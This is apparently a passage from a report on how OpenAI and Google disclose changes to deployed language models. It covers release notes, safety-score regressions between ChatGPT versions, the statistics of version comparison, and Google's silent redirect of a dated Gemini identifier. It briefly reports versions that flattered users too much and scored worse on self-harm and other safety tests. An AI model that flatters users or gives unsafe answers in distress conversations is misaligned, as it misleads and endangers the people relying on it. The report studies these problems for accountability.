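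The record on known limitations is worse. The table shows what the model release notes contain for updates to ChatGPT's voice and chat models released after the promise. The last row comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's entries.

| Date | Update | Known limitations in the note |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2025 | Advanced Voice | Lower audio quality at times; rare sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or music |
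| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: users in distress | None |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: personality | None |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: tone and clarity | None |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: accuracy and tone | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: style | None for behaviour; the note announces the removal of a writing tool |
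| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6: shorter, less flattering answers | None |

The voice note is a good example of what OpenAI had promised. It describes what might get worse and how often, and adds that the problem is more noticeable with some voices. A note of 10 June 2025 for the reasoning model o3-pro also has a limitations section, but the section lists only unavailable features, and the note refers readers to the o3 card for safety. After that month, the notes for these chat updates describe improvements and almost nothing else. In October 2025, OpenAI began publishing cards for individual ChatGPT versions, which are a better place to describe regressions in detail. But OpenAI had promised to explain limitations when announcing an update, and a user who reads only the announcement still learns about little except the improvements.

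Outsiders can hardly check OpenAI's promise to block launches, because no release note appears if the company stops an update over a tester's dislike of its personality. OpenAI quickly withdrew o4-mini, but it did so in response to content flags after deployment. It also said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its review, but the release notes don't include any scores from them.

The GPT-6 update of October 2026 is indirect evidence. OpenAI released it partly to reduce "overly flattering language" for free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who had not signed in, so the version they had been using must have flattered people more than OpenAI wanted. The new tests may have missed this, or OpenAI may have judged the flattery too mild to delay a launch, which could be a reasonable decision. OpenAI also published an addendum to its GPT-6 Luna card the same day,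 which may cover the same update. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise has any force unless OpenAI publishes each version's sycophancy score and the score at which it would refuse to launch.

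## Testing each new version against the last: ChatGPT's models since 2025

Since October 2025, OpenAI has published safety scores for individual versions of ChatGPT's models, usually next to an earlier version's scores on the same tests. GPT-4o's release notes included no such scores. Readers can now see what got worse as well as what improved. How much they can conclude depends on which earlier version OpenAI chose, how many prompts it used and what it did about the regressions.

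### How to compare two versions

A comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the baseline version. This is normally the version people are using now, and the developer needs a working copy of it as well as its old scores.
2. Give both versions the same prompts under the same settings, and score all the answers with the same grader. The grader is usually another language model that checks each answer against a written policy.
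3. Calculate whether chance could explain the difference in scores.
4. Investigate every regression. Read the failed answers, look for mistakes in the test itself, and repeat the test with new prompts.
5. Decide on the release by limits that the developer set before it saw the results, and publish both sets of scores.

The same grader has to score both versions because graders make mistakes. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of safe answers lowers both versions' scores by about the same amount, so the difference hardly changes. But if the developer scored the old version a year ago with a more lenient grader, the new version will look worse even if it behaves identically.

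Setup mistakes can also distort scores. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Chance also produces false alarms, so a developer that runs 21 tests at the 5% significance level should expect about one significant difference even if nothing has changed. Repeating the test on new prompts will usually expose a false alarm.

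### How many prompts a test needs

A test with too few prompts will miss real regressions. If each version gets its own set of prompts, the number each one needs is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' pass rates. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk of a false alarm that the developer accepts, and is 1.96 for a level of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and is 0.842 for a power of 80%.

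Suppose the old version passes 95% of the time and the new one 94%:

1. (1.96 + 0.842)² is about 7.85.
2. 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1039.
3. The squared difference is 0.01² = 0.0001.
4. n is 7.85 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,200 prompts per version.

A fall from 95% to 90% would need only about 430, because the required number depends on the square of the difference.

Running identical prompts on both versions can reduce the number a lot. Some prompts are much harder than others, and with separate sets one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. With a shared set, only the prompts on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. If *b* is the share that only the old version passes and *c* the share that only the new one passes, then:

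n ≈ 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If *b* is 2% and *c* is 1%, the pass rate still falls by one point, but about 2,350 prompts are enough. If the two versions failed on unrelated prompts, *b* would be 5.7% and *c* 4.7% in the example above, and the formula would again give about 8,200 prompts.

The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI used in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), checks whether two versions run on the same prompts differ significantly. Suppose the old version passes 380 of 400 prompts and the new one passes 368. On 18 prompts only the old version passes, and on 6 only the new one does. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2.3% of the time. The fall is therefore significant at the 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would give a probability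 of about 8.5%, so the fall would not count as significant.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version's test scores with those of the 15 August version. The addendum is dated 27 October, so people had used the new version for 24 days before the scores came out.

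| Share of answers without disallowed content | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The tests in the first two rows did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version. OpenAI could still run them on that version because it had kept a copy.

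OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the gains may be larger than the overall improvement. A developer has usually trained the new version to fix the old version's known weaknesses, but the tests may include few of the weaknesses that only the new version has. Adding a random sample of ordinary conversations would help correct for this.

The addendum also shows a likely regression that OpenAI did not discuss. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. That increase is about 2.7 standard errors if the answers are independent, but because the published figures are rounded, it could be as small as 1.8 standard errors.

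OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every test of disallowed content, but worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI called the drop in the mental health score from 94.4% to 88.3% a "slight regression", but the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. Failure rates show such changes more clearly than pass rates when scores are close to 100%.

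In 2026 OpenAI continued to report regressions. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content (86.6%, down from 92.6%) and on self-harm (89.5%, down from 92.3%). OpenAI then used GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and marked two changes with an asterisk as statistically significant. The score for gore fell from 86.7% to 70.3%, and the score for sexual content fell for the second release in a row, from 85.7% to 80.6%.

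### The August 2026 card

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of two models. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how much effort it puts into an answer. OpenAI had released earlier versions of both models in July, and these stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Because two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once, OpenAI tells them apart by month in *GPT-5.6 – August Updates*.

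OpenAI ran the safety tests without the safeguards it places around the model, and at the lowest effort setting offered, because most use is at that setting. The results therefore don't show how Sol behaves when a subscriber chooses a higher setting.

| Share without disallowed content | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
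| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm, standard test | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
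| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Mental health, long conversations | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The table includes two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant for which OpenAI apparently published no safety scores at the time. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the May release note, in which OpenAI promised answers that were "easier to read" and had fewer bullet points. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) summarizes the June update as better at recognizing goals, following complex instructions and finding local results. Safety scores also changed a great deal. With the May update, the score for sexual content involving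 minors rose by 16 points and the score for gore by 19. With the June update, failures in long self-harm conversations fell from 14.8% to 3.3%. These changes became public on 6 August, 70 days after the May update and on the day OpenAI replaced the June version.

OpenAI compared Sol mainly with the June update and found significant regressions in three areas, which were gore, sexual content and long conversations about self-harm. In the conversation tests, a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw out bad answers, and a grader checks every message the model writes. Sol's failure rate on self-harm was 9.9%, three times that of the version it replaced.

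Luna's failure rate on the same test was 8.9%. OpenAI's discussion of the conversation tests covers only Sol, although Luna was to become the default for everyone on the free plan. OpenAI also named gore as the one category in which Luna was not comparable with the June update, but did not say whether Luna was better or worse. Luna was better, with a higher score.

### What "comparable" means

OpenAI calls two scores comparable if the difference is not statistically significant, which is weak reassurance when a test has few prompts. The August card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores all match whole numbers of passes out of 53, and the hate scores match whole numbers out of 57. If there were 53 extremism prompts, the June update passed 50 and Sol passed 48.

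The exact McNemar test can't show a significant difference at the 5% level unless results change on at least six prompts, even if every change is in the same direction. On a set of 53 prompts, a new version could fail five that the previous version passed, a drop of more than nine percentage points, and still count as comparable. For Sol's result on extremism, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 6.

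The August card also introduced tests for users under 18. The score on eating disorders was 63.5% for the June update and 80.8% for Sol, yet OpenAI reports no significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions in these tests. In an ordinary unpaired test, a 17-point gain would fail to reach significance only with about 50 prompts or fewer, so either the set was that small or OpenAI's statement does not apply to every row.

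A stricter rule would require evidence that the new version is not much worse. For example, a developer could release it only if the confidence interval for the change in score excludes a drop of three points or more. A small test set would then make a release harder to justify, so the developer would have a reason to collect more prompts.

OpenAI rated Sol as comparable with the June update on sexual content involving minors, where Sol scored 92.2% and the June update scored 93.9%. But the May update had scored 99.1%, so Sol failed more than eight times as often as a version people had used ten weeks earlier.

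### Why OpenAI released the August versions

For sexual content, OpenAI cited an additional safeguard outside the model meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. It gave no score for the model and the safeguard together. For gore, it described additional protection only for users it believes may be under 18.

For self-harm, OpenAI relied on online tests with users, in which it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI had cited the same finding for self-harm in March, when it released GPT-5.3 Instant, and for all three subjects in May. Each time, it promised to investigate why its offline and online results differed. The passages that repeat this promise in the May and August cards don't report what the earlier investigations found.

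Offline and online tests can give different results without either being wrong. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its offline tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models. Online tests measure ordinary use, presumably with ChatGPT's other safeguards in place. A new version can match its predecessor in most conversations but do worse in the rare ones that go badly.

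Those rare conversations matter most for self-harm, and online tests measure them poorly. OpenAI acknowledged in the same addendum that undesirable responses are so rare, and its online tests so small, that the results have wide error bars. By the sample-size formula, if one conversation in 10,000 contains an undesirable response and the new version triples that rate, a test needs roughly 80,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the rate is one in 100,000, it needs almost 800,000. In August OpenAI published neither the number of conversations nor the error bars, so readers can't tell whether its online test could have detected a tripling.

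OpenAI reported that Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and its score on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' questions, rose from 38.4 to 54.0. Sol also did better on long self-harm conversations than the original GPT-5.5 Instant. These were good reasons to want the new models, but OpenAI could have kept the June version in place while it worked on the regression. After the sycophancy update of 2025, it had promised that problems with behaviour could block a launch even if online results were good. This time its own test showed a significant regression, and it launched anyway. It published the regression on the day of release but did not say what score would have led it to delay the launch.

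### The same risk categories

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept both August models in the same categories as the July versions: High for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity, and below High for AI self-improvement. It also kept the same safeguards.

The biology results support this well. Both models passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High category. On two tests for the higher Critical category, Sol scored far below the thresholds and slightly below its July version. In 5.3% of tasks, it identified the one protein design that binds to its target, compared with 7.6% for the July version and a threshold of 30%. In DNA design, it beat a freely available tool 12.6% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the July version and a threshold of 90%. OpenAI skipped a third test because a model must reach the thresholds on at least two of the three to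 be rated Critical, so the result could not have changed the category.

The evidence on cybersecurity is less direct. OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints instead of the released models, and said it had added no training meant to improve hacking after those checkpoints. Sol solved 97% of the hacking competition tasks, which leaves little room to detect an improvement over an earlier version. OpenAI ran no tests for self-improvement, because Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version.

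### Choosing between two baselines

OpenAI compared the new version of Sol with the July version on severe risks, but with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant on everyday behaviour. GPT-5.5 Instant was the right baseline for the release decision because it was the model Sol would replace in ChatGPT. The June update was also a stricter baseline than the original GPT-5.5 Instant. On long self-harm conversations, Sol scored significantly worse than the June update but six points better than the original.

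The main safety tables for the new version of Sol have no column for the July version, so they don't show whether the findings about Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that month, still hold. Including the July results would also have helped to show what the additional training did, since a comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, a different model, may reflect many other differences.

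Testing the July versions on the safety prompts should have been practical, since OpenAI still had those versions in service and ran Sol's July version on two of the biology tests. OpenAI could object that it built the August version for everyday chats, so ChatGPT users would learn little from comparing it with a version used for coding and office work. The two versions might also need different effort settings for a fair test. These are reasons to explain the July scores carefully, but not to leave them out.

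The baseline also changes from one table to the next. The prompt injection table includes earlier versions only up to the May update and has no score for Luna, although OpenAI concludes that both new models match their predecessors. The HealthBench table uses the original GPT-5.5 Instant as its baseline, so some of Sol's 15.6-point gain on HealthBench Professional may have come with the May or June update.

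### Why readers can't combine the cards

Readers can't fill these gaps by copying scores from older cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and prompts change, so scores from earlier cards that are missing from the new table are generally not directly comparable. Its own figures show that the warning is necessary:

| Model and test | Score by date of card |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (15 August version), emotional reliance | 50.7% (October 2025), 68.8% (November 2025) |
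| GPT-5.1 Instant, non-violent illicit behaviour | 85.3% (November 2025), 65.6% (March 2026), 90.7% (May 2026) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, self-harm in long conversations | 91.1% (March 2026), 81.6% (August 2026) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, hate | 82.7% (May 2026), 100% (August 2026) |

Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant's hate score in the May card with Sol's in the August card suggests an improvement of more than 15 points. But within the August card, Sol scores slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant.

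The model may have changed as well as the test. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models. In the web copy of the GPT-5.3 Instant card, but not the PDF, OpenAI says it tested the version shipped on 26 February 2026. OpenAI updated the model on 16 March. The later cards give no version date for GPT-5.3 Instant, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 91.1% to 81.6% came from changes to the test and how much from changes to the model.

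The warning is honest, but it limits what the cards can show over time. In October 2025, OpenAI improved how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress, but that version does not appear in the safety tables of the March, May or August 2026 cards. Readers therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT's default model handled such conversations better or worse in August 2026 than it had the previous autumn. Besides rerunning an old version on each new set of tests, OpenAI could keep some prompts and their grader unchanged for several years.

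### GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October 2026

In the autumn, different versions of a model again shared a name. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were available in ChatGPT Work and Codex when OpenAI launched them in September, but not in ordinary chats, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). In October, OpenAI brought both names to ordinary chats without changing the models behind Work and Codex, according to the notes collected in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*.

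OpenAI published its safety document for the October versions on 7 October. It is broader than the August card. It covers disallowed content, users under 18, jailbreaks, long mental health conversations and alignment, including whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. A full comparison would again need both the model the new version replaced in ordinary chats and the September version with the same name as baselines.

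OpenAI published another addendum for Luna, for an update of 29 October. If it covers the version announced that day, which flatters users less, then OpenAI released the safety results at the same time as the new version, whereas the results for GPT-5 Instant a year earlier came out more than three weeks after the update. The addendum would need scores for the September version as well as the 7 October one to show how much the model had changed since its launch.

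## Replacing a version under an unchanged name: Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google redirected a dated identifier, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who had chosen that name to keep their software on one version got the newer version without changing their code. In the same week, Google overwrote the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a new edition.

### Three versions in twelve weeks

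Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro for experimental testing on 25 March 2025. It released a version with better coding in May and another in June (9to5Google). The stable release that followed was the June version under a new name. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced it in *Gemini 2.5* with "no changes from the 06-05 preview".

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | March version, free: `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` |
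| 4 April | March version, paid: `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` |
| 16 April | First edition of the model card |
| 6 May | May version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`; Google redirects the paid March identifier to it |
| 9 May | New edition of the card, covering the March and May versions |
| 5 June | June version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05` |
| 17 June | Stable release, `gemini-2.5-pro` |
| 27 June | New edition of the card |

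The March version had two identifiers because Google first offered it free for experiments and then, according to Google's *Release notes*, added a paid preview on 4 April. Paying customers could send up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily limit, which SiliconANGLE (2025) considered suitable for production applications with many users. The paid identifier pointed to the March version for 32 days.

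### What Google announced

Google announced the redirect on 6 May, near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), a post about the new version's coding skills. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". He presented this as a benefit to existing customers, who would get fewer errors when the model called other software and pay the same price.

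Launch coverage mentioned the redirect, although developers who complained called it "silent". 9to5Google reproduced Kilpatrick's sentence, and Maginative's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a Major Surprise Upgrade for Developers* paraphrased it. The developers were right that Google gave no advance notice, and requests under the old name kept succeeding without a warning. The announcement was also easy to miss. Willison (2025), in *6th May 2025*, wrote that he had rushed out an update to his software to support the new identifier before reaching the end of the post and learning that the old one now led to the same model. He objected that day to a clearly dated identifier suddenly pointing to a new model.

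Kilpatrick wrote only "03-25", which could mean either of the March version's two identifiers, but Google had redirected only the paid one. On the evening of 7 May, a developer tested the free identifier and still got the March version. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), the developer guessed that Google had temporarily undone the redirect. Another user then explained that the redirect applied only to the paid preview.

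The result also depended on which Google service a program used. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, continued to offer the March version.

| Service | Identifier requested | Version reached after 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, paid | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | May |
| Gemini API, free | `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` | March, until Google paused free access |
| Vertex AI | Either of the two | March, according to developers' tests |

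Google attributed the pause in free access to high demand. The main complaint thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, describes the Vertex AI tests. Developers fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. They compared the answers' text, length and word probabilities. The paid March identifier gave identical results to the free March identifier and completely different results from the May identifier. The match between the two March identifiers shows that the test was consistent enough for a difference to be meaningful.

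So for some weeks, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` referred to one model in the Gemini API and another in Vertex AI. Researchers who reported results under that name would also have had to say which service they used.

### How developers found out

Each Gemini API response includes a field identifying the version that produced it. In the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had requested the March version posted an API response with `models/gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` in this field. Another developer posted a similar response there after spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. A program that compared the field with the name it had requested would have detected the redirect on the first request.

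The first developer's response also helps to explain why some programs stopped working. The prompt took up 8,920 tokens (short pieces of text) and the total was 17,112, so the model had generated exactly 8,192. That was the default output limit, which included the reasoning a model does before it answers. The May version apparently reasoned for longer and reached the limit before finishing its answer. One developer in the thread got a document-search program working again by raising the limit to 32,000. Another reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Software tuned to the old model could have broken even if the new one was clearly better.

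The redirect also made some public test results misleading. One chart of how well models understand long works of fiction showed nearly equal scores for the paid March and May identifiers, but a much higher score for the free March identifier. According to the thread's author, the paid March entry was a second measurement of the May version.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant with a widely read leaderboard of models, had already tested the March version. The thread's author wrote that Aider's team had found a mistake in the published cost of that test but could not rerun it, because the paid identifier now led to the May version. The author later called this a retraction of Aider's findings, which overstates the problem if only the cost was wrong. Aider might have been able to rerun the test through Vertex AI, but developers confirmed only later that the March version was still available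 there.

### Whether a dated preview should stay fixed

The thread's author conceded that Google's documentation allowed it to change or remove preview models without notice. But the documentation did not mention dated identifiers, and the author argued that a date serves no purpose unless it marks one fixed version, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic. The author asked Google to restore the March version or, failing that, to promise that in future it would change the model behind a name only if the name contained "latest".

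Other developers thought the complaint was unreasonable. One argued that a preview is experimental and that providers routinely point old previews to newer ones. Another asked what people had thought "not for production" meant. The thread's author replied that Google had pointed undated names to newer models before but, as far as the community knew, never a dated one. Critics added that Google was charging for the preview and offering higher usage limits, and that researchers depend on previews because stable versions often arrive months later.

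Google's terms allowed it to withdraw the March version, but they contain much less on whether requests to the old name should then fail or go to a different model. A redirect spares people an outage, which helps with a demonstration or a hobby project. People who measure a model or rely on its exact behaviour are better off with a shutdown, and one developer wrote that they would rather have the endpoint go offline than debug for hours. Google could have served both groups by shutting down the dated name and offering an undated alias to people who wanted automatic upgrades.

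### Google's reply and the next replacement

Google formally responded after eight days, according to the thread's title, which its author updated to note the reply. The reply did not settle what a dated name means. Weeks later, a user who liked the upcoming stable version complained in the thread that Google hadn't clarified its naming or said whether developers could rely on the names. Google also did not restore the March version under its old name in the Gemini API.

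Google did email developers before withdrawing the May version, telling them it would end on 19 June. One recipient asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* what would happen to the March version, which they believed they were using. Another user explained that the March version had been unavailable for weeks, except on Vertex AI.

Google then redirected the May identifier as well. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer who did not know about the redirect wrote that the answers had become less detailed and less accurate, and now resembled those of the stable version. A reply confirmed that the name led to `gemini-2.5-pro` and pointed to the changelog.

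Google responded more directly to complaints about quality. When it released the June version, it said it had used feedback on the previous release to improve the model's style and structure. 9to5Google linked this to declines outside coding that some people had noticed since March. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Whitwam, 2025) also described the release as an attempt to fix problems from an earlier update.

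Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives 2 December 2025 as the shutdown date for the March, May and June previews, but the paid March identifier had stopped leading to the March version in the Gemini API almost seven months earlier. The official record therefore does not show when each version disappeared, and the shutdown date seems to apply to the name rather than the model. The same table gives 3 March 2025 as the release date of `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, three weeks before the date in the name.

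### A card that Google overwrites

Google keeps one model card for each model name and replaces the text when it has something to add. Dated copies of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card let readers compare three editions.

| Edition (2025) | Versions covered | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | March | 22 days after the free release, 12 after the paid one |
| 9 May | March and May | 3 days after the May version |
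| 27 June | Stable release | 22 days after the June preview, 10 after the stable release |

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long and lists the free March identifier as the version behind its benchmark scores. It includes some general safety results but none on severe risks such as weapons or cyberattacks, which Google promised to cover soon in a separate report. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that governance experts had already criticized Google for the delay when this edition appeared, and that one called the document "meager".

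Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) kept its title in the edition of 9 May but grew to 17 pages, including several on severe risks. Google corrected some of the March version's severe-risk figures in this edition, which suggests that it had published the uncorrected figures in another edition after 16 April. The name in the title also changed meaning. In April, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the March version, which Google now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", a change explained in a footnote. Google identifies the versions behind the benchmark scores as `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` and `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, but does not mention the paid March identifier, which it had just redirected.

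The side-by-side results are the best part of the new edition because readers could use them to check complaints about the May version. A forum user counted worse scores in ten of twelve comparisons. Google's table gives both versions' scores on eleven benchmarks, one of them at two text lengths, and the May version did worse on nine. It gained up to five points on the two tests of writing and editing code. Seven of the nine drops were about two points or less, so Google's description of the two versions as broadly similar outside coding was defensible. If the versions were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 6.5% of the time, so the results are modest evidence of a small general decline.

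Google reported each version's safety results as percentage-point changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. In the first three rows below, a larger drop means fewer violations of Google's content rules. In the last two, a larger rise is better.

| Test | March version, April edition | March version, May edition | May version, May edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
| Safety across languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
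| Safety with images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

Google had improved its tests between the two editions, so it reran them on the March version and, like OpenAI, warned against comparing figures across cards. On the same tests, the May version did better than the March version on image safety and instruction following. Only safety across languages declined, by about a quarter of a point. Someone who had saved the April edition and compared its figures with those for the May version would have wrongly concluded that image safety and instruction following had got worse.

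However, readers who had only the new edition could not see that the March version's advantage on images had shrunk from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google did not say how much each change to the tests had contributed. Neither edition gave absolute violation rates, so readers can't tell how often any of these models broke the rules.

### What Google retested for the May version

A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below this level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

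The March version had stayed under the alert threshold in every area except help with cyberattacks, so Google repeated only a subset of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. The May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version, and Google concluded that the new version had not reached the critical level either. The May version's column has "N/A" for weapons, machine learning research and deception.

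Google reasonably relied on the March results for most areas, since only six weeks had passed. Relying on them was hardest to justify for machine learning research, because Google advertised the May version as much better at coding and had tested the March version on five research tasks that consist largely of writing code. Rerunning those five tasks would have shown whether the advertised improvement increased the risk it was most likely to affect.

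Google also has staff outside the development team test each model, using prompts it keeps from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass. For the May version, Google reported this kind of testing only for child safety. It reported only the automated tests in the table above for hate speech, dangerous instructions and the other content rules.

On 12 June, a week after the June version of the model came out, Google was still offering the 9 May edition of the model card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), updated on 27 June, dropped "Preview" from the title and referred readers to a longer technical report. Google had planned only one such report for each model family, after the stable release, so people who used the March or May version while it was current had to rely on the card.

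### How Google documents Gemini updates in 2026

In 2026 Google often gives an updated model a new number and its own card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between 19 May and 2 September. Google also seems to publish cards sooner than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card came three weeks late. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same dates as the models' releases.

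When each version has its own card, the results for one version remain available after the next is released. Separate cards don't help much when Google redirects a name to a different model, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash in October, because a developer who looks up the card for the name in their code will read about a model their code no longer uses.

Google can still overwrite a model card. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) again warns that the text "may be updated from time-to-time". The public list of cards has one link and at most one date for each card, with no links to earlier editions. It marks cards as "updated" even if the date is the day the model came out, so readers can't tell a revised card from an unrevised one. Gemini 4 Argon's card is dated 13 October 2026, but the list doesn't show what Google changed that day, if anything.

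Some edits are trivial. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores successive copies of company documents, found that the only change to a Gemini card between 6 July and 7 August 2026 was in its list of other recent cards. A reader without both copies could not have ruled out a change to the safety results. Google could show what changed by keeping every edition at its own address and starting each new one with a list of changes and the identifiers of the versions it tested.

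Google has also left dates out of many newer identifiers. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records the general release of `gemini-4-hydrogen` on 12 November 2026. An undated name avoids the misunderstanding of May 2025 because it does not imply a version from a particular day, but readers could not tell from it whether Google had retrained the model since publishing the card.

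## How users and researchers are told that a model has changed

Google announced its May 2025 redirect near the end of a blog post, and some affected developers found out only when their software stopped working as expected. AI companies have several other ways to announce a change. Each reaches a different group, and only a few include safety results.

| Channel | Who sees it | How soon | Safety results |
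|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Programmers, in their own code | At release, unless it is an alias | None |
| Version field in an API response | Programmers who log it | With every response | None |
| Product release notes | App users who look them up | Often the same day, sometimes weeks later | Rarely |
| API changelog | Programmers who check it | Usually the same day | None, but sometimes a link to a card |
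| Deprecation email | Customers still using the model | Weeks or months ahead | None |
| Published system prompt | Anyone who looks it up | Whenever the developer posts it | None |
| System card or addendum | Mostly researchers, journalists and large customers | From the day of release to ten weeks later | Yes |
| Changelog in a card | People who return to the card | When the developer posts the new edition | Sometimes, as corrections |

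### Identifiers and response fields

Programmers who use an alias can't tell from the identifier that the model has changed, because the alias stays the same when the developer points it to a new snapshot. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot. Until the alias moved, someone using it and someone using the new snapshot's own identifier could have been using different versions while both thought they had the latest.

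An alias and the version it points to can both have undated names. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer listed the models that would remain available after the next round of shutdowns. The list shows `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

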